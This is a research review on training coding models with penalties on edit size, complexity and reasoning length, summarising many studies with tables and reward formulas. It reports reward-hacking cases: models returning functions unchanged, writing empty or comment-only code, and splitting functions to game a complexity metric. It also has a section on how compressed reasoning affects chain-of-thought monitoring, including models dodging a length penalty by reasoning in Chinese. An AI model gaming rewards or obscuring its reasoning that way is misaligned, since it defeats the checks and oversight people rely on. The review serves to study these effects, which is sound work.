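In plain supervised training, the model imitates the known smallest repairs. A second version samples eight repairs per program from the model itself and trains it to imitate the three smallest that pass. Preference training makes the smallest passing repair more likely relative to the largest. The last column of the table shows the change in the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark on which it scored 32.6% before training.

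| Training method | Passes, bug types seen in training | Passes, new bug types | Excess edit distance, new types | Added complexity, new types | LiveCodeBench, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 0.006 | −14.9 |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.501 | −6.9 |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 0.348 | −4.6 |
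| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 | +0.6 |

A model trained by plain imitation does very well on familiar types of bug but fails on most programs with new ones. It seems to have learned to reverse a fixed list of changes rather than to find bugs. Its edits on new bug types are tiny, but that measurement covers only the minority of programs it still repaired.

The other three methods pass about equally often on new bugs, but reinforcement learning leaves roughly half as much excess and doesn't damage general programming skill. It also trained on more samples, 16 repairs per program instead of eight. When Zhu and colleagues reduced this to eight, the pass rate was 76.3% and the excess was 0.030, so the extra samples don't explain the smaller edits.

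A second run of the comparison, with exactly one bug per program, included the untrained model. Reinforcement learning cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and barely changed the pass rate, which was 75.3% compared with 74.5% before training. Preference training cut the excess further, to 0.013, but its pass rate dropped to 64.0%.

Learning to edit less seems to require little change to the model. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. With the largest add-on they tried, the model had a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess of 0.051, practically the same as after training every weight. They conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference rather than a new skill. This fits the expectation that a conciseness penalty mainly increases how often a model produces solutions it was already capable of.

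The preference for smaller edits also carried over to Java, which was not in the training data. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, the 4B model's successful repairs changed 35 tokens on average after training, down from 52. For a 14B model, the average fell from 40 to 35. Pass rates hardly changed from about 7% and 15%, so the result covers only the small share of bugs that these models could fix.

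### Penalising complexity or the length of whole programs

Penalising complexity directly did not make code simpler in Zhu and colleagues' one attempt. When they added cognitive complexity to the reward, excess edit distance tripled to 0.151 and added complexity rose to 0.77 points, compared with 0.68 when they rewarded correctness alone. They suspect that the score is too coarse for small repairs. Most one-token fixes add no branches, so the score rarely differs between a good repair and a slightly bloated one. This was one setting on one kind of task, and a complexity penalty may work better on larger programs, where complexity varies more.

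A whole program has no earlier version to stay close to, so a penalty has to act on its length. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, tested such a penalty on drawings. They trained OmniSVG-4B to look at a picture and write a program that redraws it in SVG, a language that describes images as lines, curves and colours. The main reward was the similarity between the finished drawing and the picture. To this they added a length term, multiplied by a weight w:

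$$1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\ \ell - L/2)}{L}\right)^2$$

Here ℓ is the length of the model's program and L is the length of a reference program, both in tokens. A program up to half as long as the reference gets the maximum of 1, a program of the same length gets 0.75, and a program 1.5 times as long gets 0.

Kaduri and colleagues tried six weights between 0.3 and 20. A moderate weight shortened the programs and also improved several measures of how well the drawings matched. This was possible because the untrained model often repeated commands that made the program longer without visibly changing the drawing. Heavier weights shortened the programs further but made the drawings clearly worse.

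The penalty applies however poor the drawing is, so at heavy weights a blank drawing can score higher than a perfect one. The similarity score is −1 for a blank drawing and 1 for a perfect one. With a penalty weight of w, a nearly empty program that draws nothing therefore scores about w − 1, while a program that draws perfectly and is as long as the reference scores 1 + 0.75w. The blank drawing scores higher when w is above 8, which is true of two of the six weights, 10 and 20.

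Changing the main reward worked better than any penalty weight. Kaduri and colleagues rendered the unfinished drawing after each command and rewarded the command's tokens by how much it had improved the picture, so a command that changed nothing earned nothing. On a test set of illustrations, this method produced programs of about 2,500 tokens, compared with 5,700 for training on the finished picture alone and 11,300 before training. Its drawings also scored better on all six quality measures than those from any penalty weight, including one that gave shorter programs.

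So at least some of the superfluous code came from a reward that could not distinguish useful commands from useless ones. A reward that scores unfinished programs would be hard to build for most software, because a half-written program usually cannot run, let alone pass half of its tests. Training on the finished picture alone also halved the length of whole programs, so a reward without a length term can shorten code. This may not apply as well to ordinary code. The drawing programs are flat lists of commands with no functions or branches, so a shorter one is nearly always simpler.

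### Asking for small edits instead

Telling a model to change as little as possible takes little effort, so training is only worthwhile if it works better than that instruction. Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, this request cut added complexity by 27% and excess edits by a third, and raised the average pass rate from 81.5% to 83.7%. The models that edited most heavily improved the most. For example, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning went from an excess of 0.299 to 0.159.

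Stricter wording had a larger effect. Qwen3-14B's excess was 0.123 with the ordinary request, 0.035 when asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. Its pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%. The edits under the two stricter prompts are about as small as those from the trained models, though the models and tests differ. The training comparison doesn't include an untrained model with a strict instruction, so it is hard to say how much training adds beyond such an instruction.

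Other experiments give less reason to rely on instructions. Ke and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for minimal changes. It raised the 7B model's rate of small repairs in Python from 61% to 67%, well short of the 82% achieved by training, and had no effect on the 3B model. In Verilog, the sentence raised GPT-4's rate of small repairs from 2% to 22% but lowered its pass rate from 70% to 56%. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures in the same test.

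Zhong and colleagues gave the untrained Olmo3 7B a detailed list of things to leave alone, including variable names, control flow and error-handling style. Its edits became slightly smaller on functions written by three of the five models and larger on those written by the other two. Its pass rate fell from 17% to 12% on Qwen3.5's functions and rose from 12% to 19% on Haiku's.

Model strength probably explains some of this disagreement, since the instruction failed most clearly with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The task may matter too, because "change as little as possible" is easy to apply to a single planted bug but much vaguer when the job is to add behaviour. For a strong model and a small repair, a strict instruction is the obvious thing to try first. Training is easier to justify for small models, and for products whose users won't think to ask for small edits.

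### Larger programs and new features

The three code-editing experiments trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to change one function at a time, and two of them covered only repairs. A model that has learned to fix an off-by-one error by changing one line might still build a needless class hierarchy when asked for a new feature. A penalty on edit size would not help much there, because a new feature has to add code.

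Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) studied work of this size in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, using feedback instead of training. Four models worked as agents on three benchmarks. In Commit0 they rebuilt Python libraries from specifications, in SlopCodeBench they repeatedly extended their own programs, and in SWE-EVO they updated published projects to the next release. After each change, the agent received a list of the functions it had just edited whose cyclomatic complexity was above 6, and was asked to bring them under that limit. A control group received the same general instructions at the same points, but no measurements.

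The main outcome was a version of structural erosion, defined here as the share of a program's complexity in functions with a score above 10. On SlopCodeBench, the feedback cut GPT-6 Luna's share from 0.70 to under 0.01 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 0.43 to almost zero. On Commit0, Luna's share fell from 0.31 to about 0.05 and Flash's from 0.25 to 0.13. The effects on SWE-EVO were tiny, partly because most of the code there already existed.

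Much of this improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones. Chapados and colleagues checked this by merging helper functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8 to 18% of the improvement then remained on SlopCodeBench, and 3 to 46% on Commit0. The total number of branches is a fairer measure of whether the code became simpler. It fell by 14 to 21% on SlopCodeBench. On Commit0 it fell by 16% for Luna but changed by less than 4% for DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 Flash, so those two had mostly rearranged their code. A training penalty on erosion would encourage the same rearrangement.

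The feedback had no clear effect on correctness, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a loss of several percentage points. When the agents also received reports on untested lines, one analysis of SlopCodeBench found a small drop in correctness. General instructions sometimes accounted for most of the reduction in erosion. For Claude Haiku 5.5 on SlopCodeBench, they lowered erosion by 0.383 compared with no messages, and adding the measurements lowered it by only another 0.045.

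### Trimming patches and choosing among attempts

Developers can also shorten a model's patch afterwards, without changing the model. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's edits by the test run that followed them. It removes one group at a time, starting with the latest, and keeps each removal if the tests still pass. It then does the same with the edits to each file, and finally with single edits. In one repair to the Linux kernel, an agent had changed 21 lines, but only three were necessary, and those three matched the developer's own fix.

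Across four agents repairing kernel bugs, the method shortened patches by 18 to 33%. Mathai and colleagues checked the results by rerunning the crash and asking a language model whether each patch was equivalent to the developer's. The share of patches that passed both checks changed by at most about one percentage point. Agents were much worse at trimming their own patches, removing 13% at most. Depending on the agent and what it was shown, 4% to 45% of the resulting patches were invalid, for instance because the bug had returned or the patch had grown.

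Mathai and colleagues explain the excess code as left over from failed attempts. Goel and colleagues, working mainly on Python projects, traced most of it to writing the solution itself. The results of *TRIM* fit a mixture of the two explanations. Dropping whole groups of edits, as one would to remove a failed attempt, accounted for between a third and two thirds of the reduction, and smaller cuts within the remaining groups accounted for the rest.

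Trimming works only when a patch has separable parts. In 140 of the 433 kernel bugs that the agents repaired, the patch was a single edit, so there was nothing to remove. Trimming also has the same weakness as the revert test. The only test of the kernel patches was a script that reproduces the crash, so trimming can remove a sensible check that the script never triggers.

Another option is best-of-n sampling, in which a model makes several attempts and an automatic ranking picks one. This baseline is hard to beat. Kadam compared it with 66 published techniques for improving readability, speed or security on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Of these techniques, 51 improved their main target over a single attempt, but only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons.

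This test suggests that edit penalties should have to do better than picking the smallest working edit from several attempts, although it did not test edit penalties in particular. Data from Ke and colleagues allow a rough version of that comparison. The table compares one attempt by the penalised model with ten by the untrained model, assuming that someone always spots a small repair if the ten contain one.

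| Model and language | Untrained, at least one small repair in ten attempts | Trained with penalty, small repair in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 61% | 68% |
| 7B, Python | 74% | 82% |
| 3B, Verilog | 55% | 37% |
| 7B, Verilog | 54% | 68% |

Training with the penalty beats sampling the untrained model ten times in three of the four cases, even if the best attempt is always chosen. The exception is the 3B model in Verilog, where sampling is clearly better. Asking the untrained models for minimal changes raises their figures by at most four percentage points and does not change which method is ahead in any row. Sampling ten attempts also takes about ten times as much compute on every task, and it requires tests to identify the ones that work.

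## Does penalising reasoning or agent runs make the code simpler?

Penalising the length of reasoning or of whole agent runs makes models write fewer tokens, often with little loss of accuracy. But no study seems to have measured whether such a penalty also makes the finished code simpler. The closest evidence, from Xiaomi, concerns the reverse effect. When a grader favoured smaller and more precise patches, the agent's runs also lengthened more slowly.

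### What laboratories penalise, and why

Most length penalties in use count the text a model writes before its answer, mainly to save computation. According to *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), researchers have mostly tried penalising whole agent runs in simpler tasks such as web search, and have only recently done so when training coding agents.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, discloses one such penalty in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It subtracts

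$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

from the reward. Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens in the agent's thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q set how quickly the curve flattens. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first unit of x costs 0.83 and the hundredth costs 0.10. Cursor wants the model to answer easy requests quickly but think longer about hard ones, and an extra step matters more to a user when the whole job needs only a few.

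The sum includes new code, since an agent writes its edits as tool calls, but code is only one of many items in it. Cursor rewards coding style separately, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the length penalty to keep the code tidy. The effect it reports is a change in the agent's behaviour, with the model learning to make several tool calls at once.

Moonshot's reward for Kimi k1.5 also measures the length of the whole response. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains an agent to judge code, uses a penalty inspired by a later Kimi report. The penalty applies only to high-scoring runs that are long for their group, and only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. It is again meant to save computation, because long responses slow down training.

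### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Shorter reasoning can improve a model's code up to a point. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares models that differ mainly in how strongly training penalised length. One of its penalties has the same sigmoid shape as EA-GRPO's, but uses response length instead of edit size. Another method gives short correct responses more weight in the update without changing the reward. The third, Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), is the one used for code. Its reward is

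$$c - \beta \, \ell \, \max\left(\text{acc}, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the response's length, acc is the share of correct responses to that task, and G is the group size. With β = 0.00001, a response of 5,000 tokens loses 0.05 on a task that the model always solves and 0.01 on one that it solves a fifth of the time.

For the code experiments, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on DeepCoder-Preview, a collection of programming problems, with various values of β. They tested the models on HumanEval, the 164 Python problems introduced with Codex, and on MBPP+, another set of short Python problems with extra tests. On both, accuracy rose with average response length and then fell.

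Most of the mathematics results show a similar pattern. On one set of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% without a length penalty, writing over 12,000 tokens per response, and 24.7% with a penalty that reduced responses to about 6,600 tokens. Scores still declined at long lengths when the researchers doubled the token limit, so the decline was not caused by responses being cut off. On the hardest of the four mathematics tests, however, two of the three models kept improving as their responses got longer, so the best length seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model.

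The model's most common answer kept improving even where its average accuracy had stopped rising. For code, the researchers treated two programs as the same answer if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Single attempts correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-length responses | 9 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 5 with the same wrong answer, 2 others | 60% | 1 of 2 problems |
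| Long responses | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers | 5 right, 5 different wrong answers | 55% | 2 of 2 problems |

The study found that longer reasoning helps with problem B, where the right answer becomes the most common one, but increases errors on problem A. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to go wrong. A user who takes the first program the model writes would therefore prefer shorter reasoning than one who samples many programs and picks the most common behaviour.

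These lengths are for whole responses, so the peak does not show whether the programs themselves got longer or simpler.

### Why a hard limit can lower accuracy

When accuracy falls under a length penalty, the training algorithm may be the cause rather than the shorter responses. The simplest penalty is truncation, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed length. Earlier attempts at this often reduced accuracy. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the loss came from the training algorithm and could be recovered without changing the penalty.

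One study trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Cutting off responses made the rewards noisier, because a response on its way to the right answer could score zero. Tighter limits made the advantages vary more. Under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each small group, this noise biased the updates and accuracy kept falling. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead recovered about three percentage points of accuracy at roughly the same response length.

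The model also stopped exploring different lines of reasoning. GRPO ignores a token in an update if its probability has already moved too far. This affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to switch to another approach. Allowing larger increases in probability kept these tokens in the updates and preserved more variety.

The remaining problem was a shortage of useful groups of responses. At the start of training, all 16 responses in a group scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of the problems. These easy problems trained the model to give very short responses, which settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. Discarding both kinds of group let the model use the full 4,000 tokens on harder problems.

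With all three changes, the average response across five mathematics benchmarks shrank from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly on each benchmark. More elaborate penalties then offered no better trade-off between length and accuracy than truncation. But when Liu, Dong and colleagues applied most of the recipe to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one competition fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, although responses became 55% shorter. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest weight changes, scaled down, to the original model.

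The experiments covered only mathematics, but the same problems could arise when training on code. Truncation may be even harsher for agents, because an agent can fix the code and then exceed the limit while checking its work.

### FrogNano: fewer tokens for a while, but more steps

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent in five rounds, with about 300 synthetic tasks in real repositories per round. The agent's reasoning grew so long that further training became expensive, so they added a length penalty from the third round onward. A successful run in which the agent writes n tokens earns

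$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength. The count includes reasoning, messages and tool calls, but not what the tools return. Because of the logarithm, every doubling beyond the allowance costs the same amount, about 0.69α. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens is as expensive as going from 20,000 to 40,000.

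Failed runs always earn zero, and a run that solves the task but hits a limit on length, turns or time earns 0.5. Before applying the penalty, Kim and colleagues discard any group whose runs all have the same test result. This prevents differences in length from supplying the whole training signal, which can happen when every run in a group passes and their rewards are standardised.

The table shows how the agent changed on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

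| Version | Tasks solved | Tokens written per run | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 |
| Round 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| Round 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| Round 3, penalty added | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 |
| Round 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 |
| Round 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 |

In the third round, the agent wrote 19% fewer tokens and solved more tasks. By the fifth round, it was writing more than before the penalty, probably partly because that round used harder tasks and doubled the context and the number of turns. A comparison of training with and without the penalty gives better evidence that the penalty works, because it limited the growth in tokens without noticeably reducing performance.

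Steps kept increasing, which makes sense because the penalty counts tokens, not turns. The agent also nearly stopped making several tool calls at once. Such calls were still common in the second round but made up only 1.7% in the final version. Cursor's penalty, which does count turns and calls, had the opposite effect. An agent seems to reduce whatever the penalty counts, so there is little reason to expect a penalty that barely depends on the code to reduce the code.

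The agent's tool use supports this. During the third round, the average number of tool calls per run fell from 52 to 39. Shell commands fell from 82% of calls to 66%, or from roughly 43 per run to 26. Edits rose from 12% of calls to 18%, but their number stayed at six or seven per run. The runs got shorter mainly because the agent issued fewer shell commands, though fewer edits would not necessarily have meant simpler code either. Kim and colleagues warn that agents trained with their method can still make "overly broad edits".

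### MiMo-V2.6: a length penalty alongside a judge of the code

Xiaomi combined a length penalty with direct grading of the code. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on two large models, a group's successful runs lose reward if they are much longer than a reference length ℓ*. This reference is a chosen quantile of the lengths of the successful runs, for example the median. A successful run of ℓ tokens receives

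$$R - X \left[\text{clip}\left(\frac{\ell/\ell^* - 1 - \delta}{s - \delta},\ 0,\ 1\right)\right]^{\gamma}$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A run can exceed the reference by a fraction δ without penalty. Beyond that, the deduction rises until it reaches its maximum, X, when the excess is a fraction s of the reference, and γ controls how slowly the rise begins. Suppose the reference is 20,000 tokens, X is 0.1, δ is 0.2, s is 1 and γ is 1. A run of 24,000 tokens then loses nothing, one of 30,000 loses 0.0375, and any run of 40,000 or more loses 0.1. The penalty applies only if enough runs in the group succeed, so the model can still explore on hard tasks.

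Xiaomi reports that this penalty slows the growth in tokens and helps the model generalise. Both models still wrote more tokens as they improved during training. Xiaomi credits the improvements in code quality to a second mechanism, in which another model grades the solutions.

This grader looks at all the runs in a group together, including their patches and test results, and ranks those that pass. It considers whether the approach is suitable and whether the patch is precise and minimal, avoids side effects, and follows the project's conventions. Training then moves part of the positive advantage from poorer solutions to better ones. Suppose a group has two passes and two failures, and each pass starts with an advantage of +0.5. If the grader gives the cleaner patch a quality factor of 1 and the other a factor of 0.5, their advantages become +0.67 and +0.33. The total stays the same, and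 both passes still have higher advantages than the failures.

Xiaomi trained the smaller model on code with and without this grader. Without it, the numbers of turns and tokens grew rapidly, more runs hit the length limit, and gains in the pass rate were hard to sustain. With it, the number of turns stayed roughly stable, tokens grew slowly, and the pass rate kept improving.

The company also had the code audited from a maintainer's point of view. Models trained without the grader increasingly added speculative branches for compatibility, swallowed exceptions, relaxed validation and exposed more functions than necessary. Models trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise patches. The report gives no figures for these differences, so their size is hard to judge. They still matter because there was little direct evidence that training for test success makes code more elaborate when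 agents work in repositories.

The comparison suggests that better code can come with shorter runs, perhaps because an agent that writes less code has less to test and debug. It does not show that shortening runs would improve the code. The grader saw the entire run and judged several qualities, so the requirement for minimal patches may have caused only part of the change.

### From shorter runs to simpler code

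A penalty on the length of an agent's run could in principle make the code simpler, because the code counts towards that length. But the incentive is weak. Suppose a run of 13,200 tokens contains a patch of 300 tokens. Under FrogNano's formula, halving the patch raises the reward by only about 0.011α, while cutting the run by 10% elsewhere raises it by 0.105α, more than nine times as much. Cutting elsewhere is usually easier too. The incentive is stronger when the program is a large part of the response, as in a short script written with little reasoning.

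Shorter runs could also make the code simpler by leaving fewer remnants of failed attempts, like those Mathai and colleagues describe in kernel patches. The gain would probably be small in projects like those Goel and colleagues studied, where agents wrote most of the unneeded code as part of the solution.

A penalty could also make code worse by discouraging exploration. When *Beyond the Verdict* applied a length penalty continuously, the median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the median number of turns from ten to seven, but the agent's success rate also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%. That agent judges code rather than writing it, but coding agents also have to explore. A coding agent that searches less of a repository to save tokens may miss an existing function and add a duplicate to the project.

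The penalty need not reduce exploration if it applies only to successful runs. In FrogNano, the share of runs in which the agent checked its work rose from 53% before training to 94% at the end. Successful runs were more likely to include a test after the last edit, so an agent that stopped testing to save tokens would probably have lost more reward than it gained.

Penalising long runs affects refactoring more, which means improving the structure of code without changing its behaviour. An agent with a working but clumsy patch can stop there, or it can use more tokens to simplify the patch and rerun the tests, which gives a shorter program but a longer run. If the tests already pass, the penalty discourages the cleanup and the correctness reward doesn't encourage it. Agents that must later extend their own code would then have to build on the clumsy version at every stage.

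More reasoning may also lead to simpler code, as it seemed to for Qwen 3.6 Plus. If so, a penalty on reasoning could make a model's edits smaller but its code harder to follow. Nobody seems to have tested this in training.

Even within a single response, the reasoning and the answer can change length independently, as Zeng and colleagues saw with answers to general questions. When they penalised answers that outgrew the reasoning, both parts grew together and the answers stayed shorter than without the penalty. The same approach could work for code, where a trainer who wants shorter programs could measure the program's length separately from the reasoning.

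Run length is also a weak predictor of whether a patch works. When Kim and colleagues picked the shortest of several runs, they solved 60.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.5% for a random choice. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the shortest run solved 38.0% of tasks, compared with 37.6% for a single attempt. These small differences concern correctness rather than simplicity, but they don't support using a short run as a sign of a good patch.

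A direct test would be to train the same agent with and without a penalty on its runs, then compare the size and complexity of successful patches for the same tasks. Until someone makes this comparison, shorter runs are evidence that the agent uses less compute, but not that it writes simpler code.

### What shorter reasoning does to oversight

Shorter reasoning may also make it harder to see why a model acted as it did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. It also raises the concern that changes in training could make the reasoning less useful for this purpose.

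In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested three forms of length pressure: a hard limit, a target length stated in the prompt, and the reward from Kimi k1.5. They then added misleading cues to other questions, such as a claim that most of a doctor's colleagues favour a wrong answer. They checked whether a second model could tell from the reasoning alone that the cue had changed the answer.

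Monitors could mostly still detect a cue's influence after the reasoning was shortened. When the cue was a user's opinion, the monitoring score, which runs from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. At the tightest target of 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including one drop from 0.87 to 0.62. Some models stopped mentioning the cue, while others mentioned it only as confirmation of a clinical argument, which hid its influence on the answer.

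The loss depended more on how far training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. One model wrote longer reasoning than another but scored 0.49 to the other's 0.83, because its reasoning had originally been much longer. A large reduction from a model's usual length is therefore a warning sign, though short reasoning is not necessarily bad.

In 11 of the 15 settings, training also made the reasoning less useful for predicting what the model would do on similar questions, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent. In a few settings, the reasoning became 40 to 65% shorter without this loss.

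Earlier results are mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one study in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, although the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. In another study they cite, length penalties made monitoring harder in toy tasks. Their own tests did not cover coding agents, whose runs are much longer and include actions that a monitor can also inspect. Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitoring in models whose reasoning had been compressed.

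## When does the penalty produce short but wrong code?

A size penalty produces short but wrong code when a model earns more reward by leaving something out than by trying to get it right. This can happen when the reward gives partial credit for unfinished work, or puts too much weight on brevity or tidiness. Missing code is hardest to detect when users need it but no test checks it, because deleting it raises the reward without making any test fail. The losses in correctness measured in training so far are mostly small, but nobody seems to have measured how much needed but untested code a penalty removes.

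### Doing nothing

Zhong and colleagues trained a model with a penalty on edit size, after which it returned 19.94% of the functions unchanged. All of these outputs are failures, because the researchers kept only tasks in which the existing function fails at least one test of the requested change.

Their reward can favor doing nothing on tasks the model finds hard. An untouched function that still builds scores about 0.6, and a correct edit the same size as the developer's scores 0.75. If a failed edit breaks the build and scores 0, editing has the higher expected reward only when it succeeds more than 80% of the time. If the failed edit still builds and passes the old tests, it scores 0.45, and the threshold drops to 50%. Before training, the model passed every test on only 12 to 24% of tasks, depending on which model had written the function.

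Leaving the function unchanged often earned no reward either. Only 19 to 37% of the unchanged functions built, presumably because the old version often no longer fitted the rest of the developer's change. For four of the five models that wrote the functions, this was still a higher build rate than the untrained model achieved by editing the same functions. The trained model also tended to leave alone the tasks it would probably have failed. On the functions by Qwen3.5 that it later returned unchanged, the untrained model's edits had passed 12% of the tests on average, compared with 23% on the others. Returning functions unchanged therefore lost fewer successes than the 19.94% figure suggests. This failure is also easy to catch by comparing the output with the original.

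Unchanged functions could have inflated the trained model's build rate, so Zhong and colleagues separately analyzed the tasks where that model made an edit. The table compares the two versions of the model on those tasks.

| Who wrote the function | Edits that build, before → after training | Average share of tests passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34% → 43% | 23% → 29% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30% → 39% | 23% → 29% |
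| Olmo3.1 32B | 35% → 41% | 28% → 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% → 49% | 20% → 36% |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 43% → 43% | 31% → 33% |

The build rate rose for every author except the model itself. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because whether it made an edit determined which tasks counted, but the gains are too large and consistent to dismiss.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the trained model often left renames unfinished. In one task, a project had replaced an error type called LexError with one called Reject, and the function needed the same change. The untrained model made the replacement, but the trained model kept the old return type and made an unrequested change elsewhere in the function. Zhong and colleagues think the size penalty makes the model more likely to skip edits that seem minor. They inspected examples but did not count them, so it is unclear how common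 the problem is.

The reward probably did not favour this mistake, because code that refers to a type that no longer exists does not compile and gets no reward. More likely, the model had learned from other tasks a general tendency to avoid edits and applied it here. If so, a pass-or-fail gate might also reduce missed renames, because it gives unchanged functions no more credit than other failures.

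### Trivial code

An empty program gets a perfect score for brevity or tidiness because it has no length, branches or style faults. If that score counts for enough of the reward, a model can learn to write empty programs instead of solving the task.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to write code with fewer security and maintainability faults. A program checked the code for these faults without running it and gave fault-free code a quality score of 1. In early experiments that used this score as the only reward, the model learned to write empty code or only comments. The score measured faults rather than length, but a size penalty without a correctness reward would have the same weakness.

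This collapse does not always happen. In a later comparison on general programming problems, Yao and colleagues again trained models on the quality score alone. The smallest model went from solving 19.7% of the problems to 4.4%, although 99.8% of its programs passed the quality check. The largest model dropped only from 59.0% to 56.5%. When the reward combined quality and test results, the smallest model solved 30.6% of the problems and the largest 66.7%. Both did at least as well as when trained on tests alone, and over 90% of their programs passed the quality check.

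Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, gave quality half the weight:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

Here r_format is 1 for a well-formed code block, r_correct is the share of tests passed, and W is a weighted count of the problems that automatic checkers find. A medium-severity problem adds 2.5 to W. A well-formed program with no such problems earns 0.7 even if it fails every test, which is more than the 0.64 earned by a program that passes every test but has one medium-severity problem.

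Adding the quality term to the reward raised the share of tests passed from 57% to 69% for Qwen 2.5 3B and from 60% to 61% for Llama 3.2 3B. For OLMo 2 1B, the share fell from 31% to 22%, although the model's total reward rose from 0.41 to 0.63. Robeyns and Aitchison report that the quality term also made code shorter on average, but do not give the lengths. In 159 blind comparisons, human judges preferred code from the Qwen model trained with the quality term 78.6% of the time, so for that model, at least, the higher score reflected better code.

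In both papers, correctness fell most for the smallest model. A weak model rarely passes the tests, so it loses little reward by failing them more often, and writing tidy code is probably easier to learn than writing correct code. A penalty that works on a large model may therefore harm a small one.

Simple checks on the output do not prevent trivial code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) checks whether the extracted code is empty and scores its style only if it parses. A Python function containing only `pass`, a statement that does nothing, gets through both checks. Yao and colleagues deduct a full point for code that fails to run, but a program that does nothing runs without error. Making the size or quality term depend on passing the tests works better. Kadam found a similar pattern in the literature on models that revise their code in response to an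 automatic checker, where correctness held up mainly when the revised code also had to pass tests.

### Fewer different attempts

A penalty can leave the success rate of single attempts almost unchanged while making repeated attempts much less useful. This happened to the 3B model that Ke and colleagues trained to repair Python. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how many of the first-attempt failures the model would fix within nine more attempts.

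| 3B model, Python | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts | First failures fixed within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.78% | 82.22% | 86.48% | 71% |
| Trained on correctness only | 80.52% | 87.26% | 88.43% | 41% |
| Trained with the penalty | 79.05% | 80.97% | 81.09% | 10% |

The penalised model repairs about four fifths of the functions almost every time and the rest almost never. When its preferred small edit is wrong, it seems to keep making the same edit or a similar one. A model that sometimes rewrites the whole function can remove a bug without locating it. Ke and colleagues did not compare the failed attempts, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

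Reinforcement learning on correctness alone also reduced variety, as the fall from 71% to 41% shows, and the penalty reduced it further. At ten attempts, the trained models differ by about 12 of the 164 functions, based on one reported run of each. In Verilog, the same 3B model did better at ten attempts with the penalty (69.93%) than without it (65.44%).

The penalty hardly affected the 7B model's variety under the paper's main settings, but it reduced variety in another run on Python, where Ke and colleagues used a stronger penalty and applied it as soon as half of a group's repairs passed. In that run, one attempt succeeded 85.06% of the time, and five attempts raised this to only 85.36%. Under the main settings, the figures were 91.19% and 92.90%.

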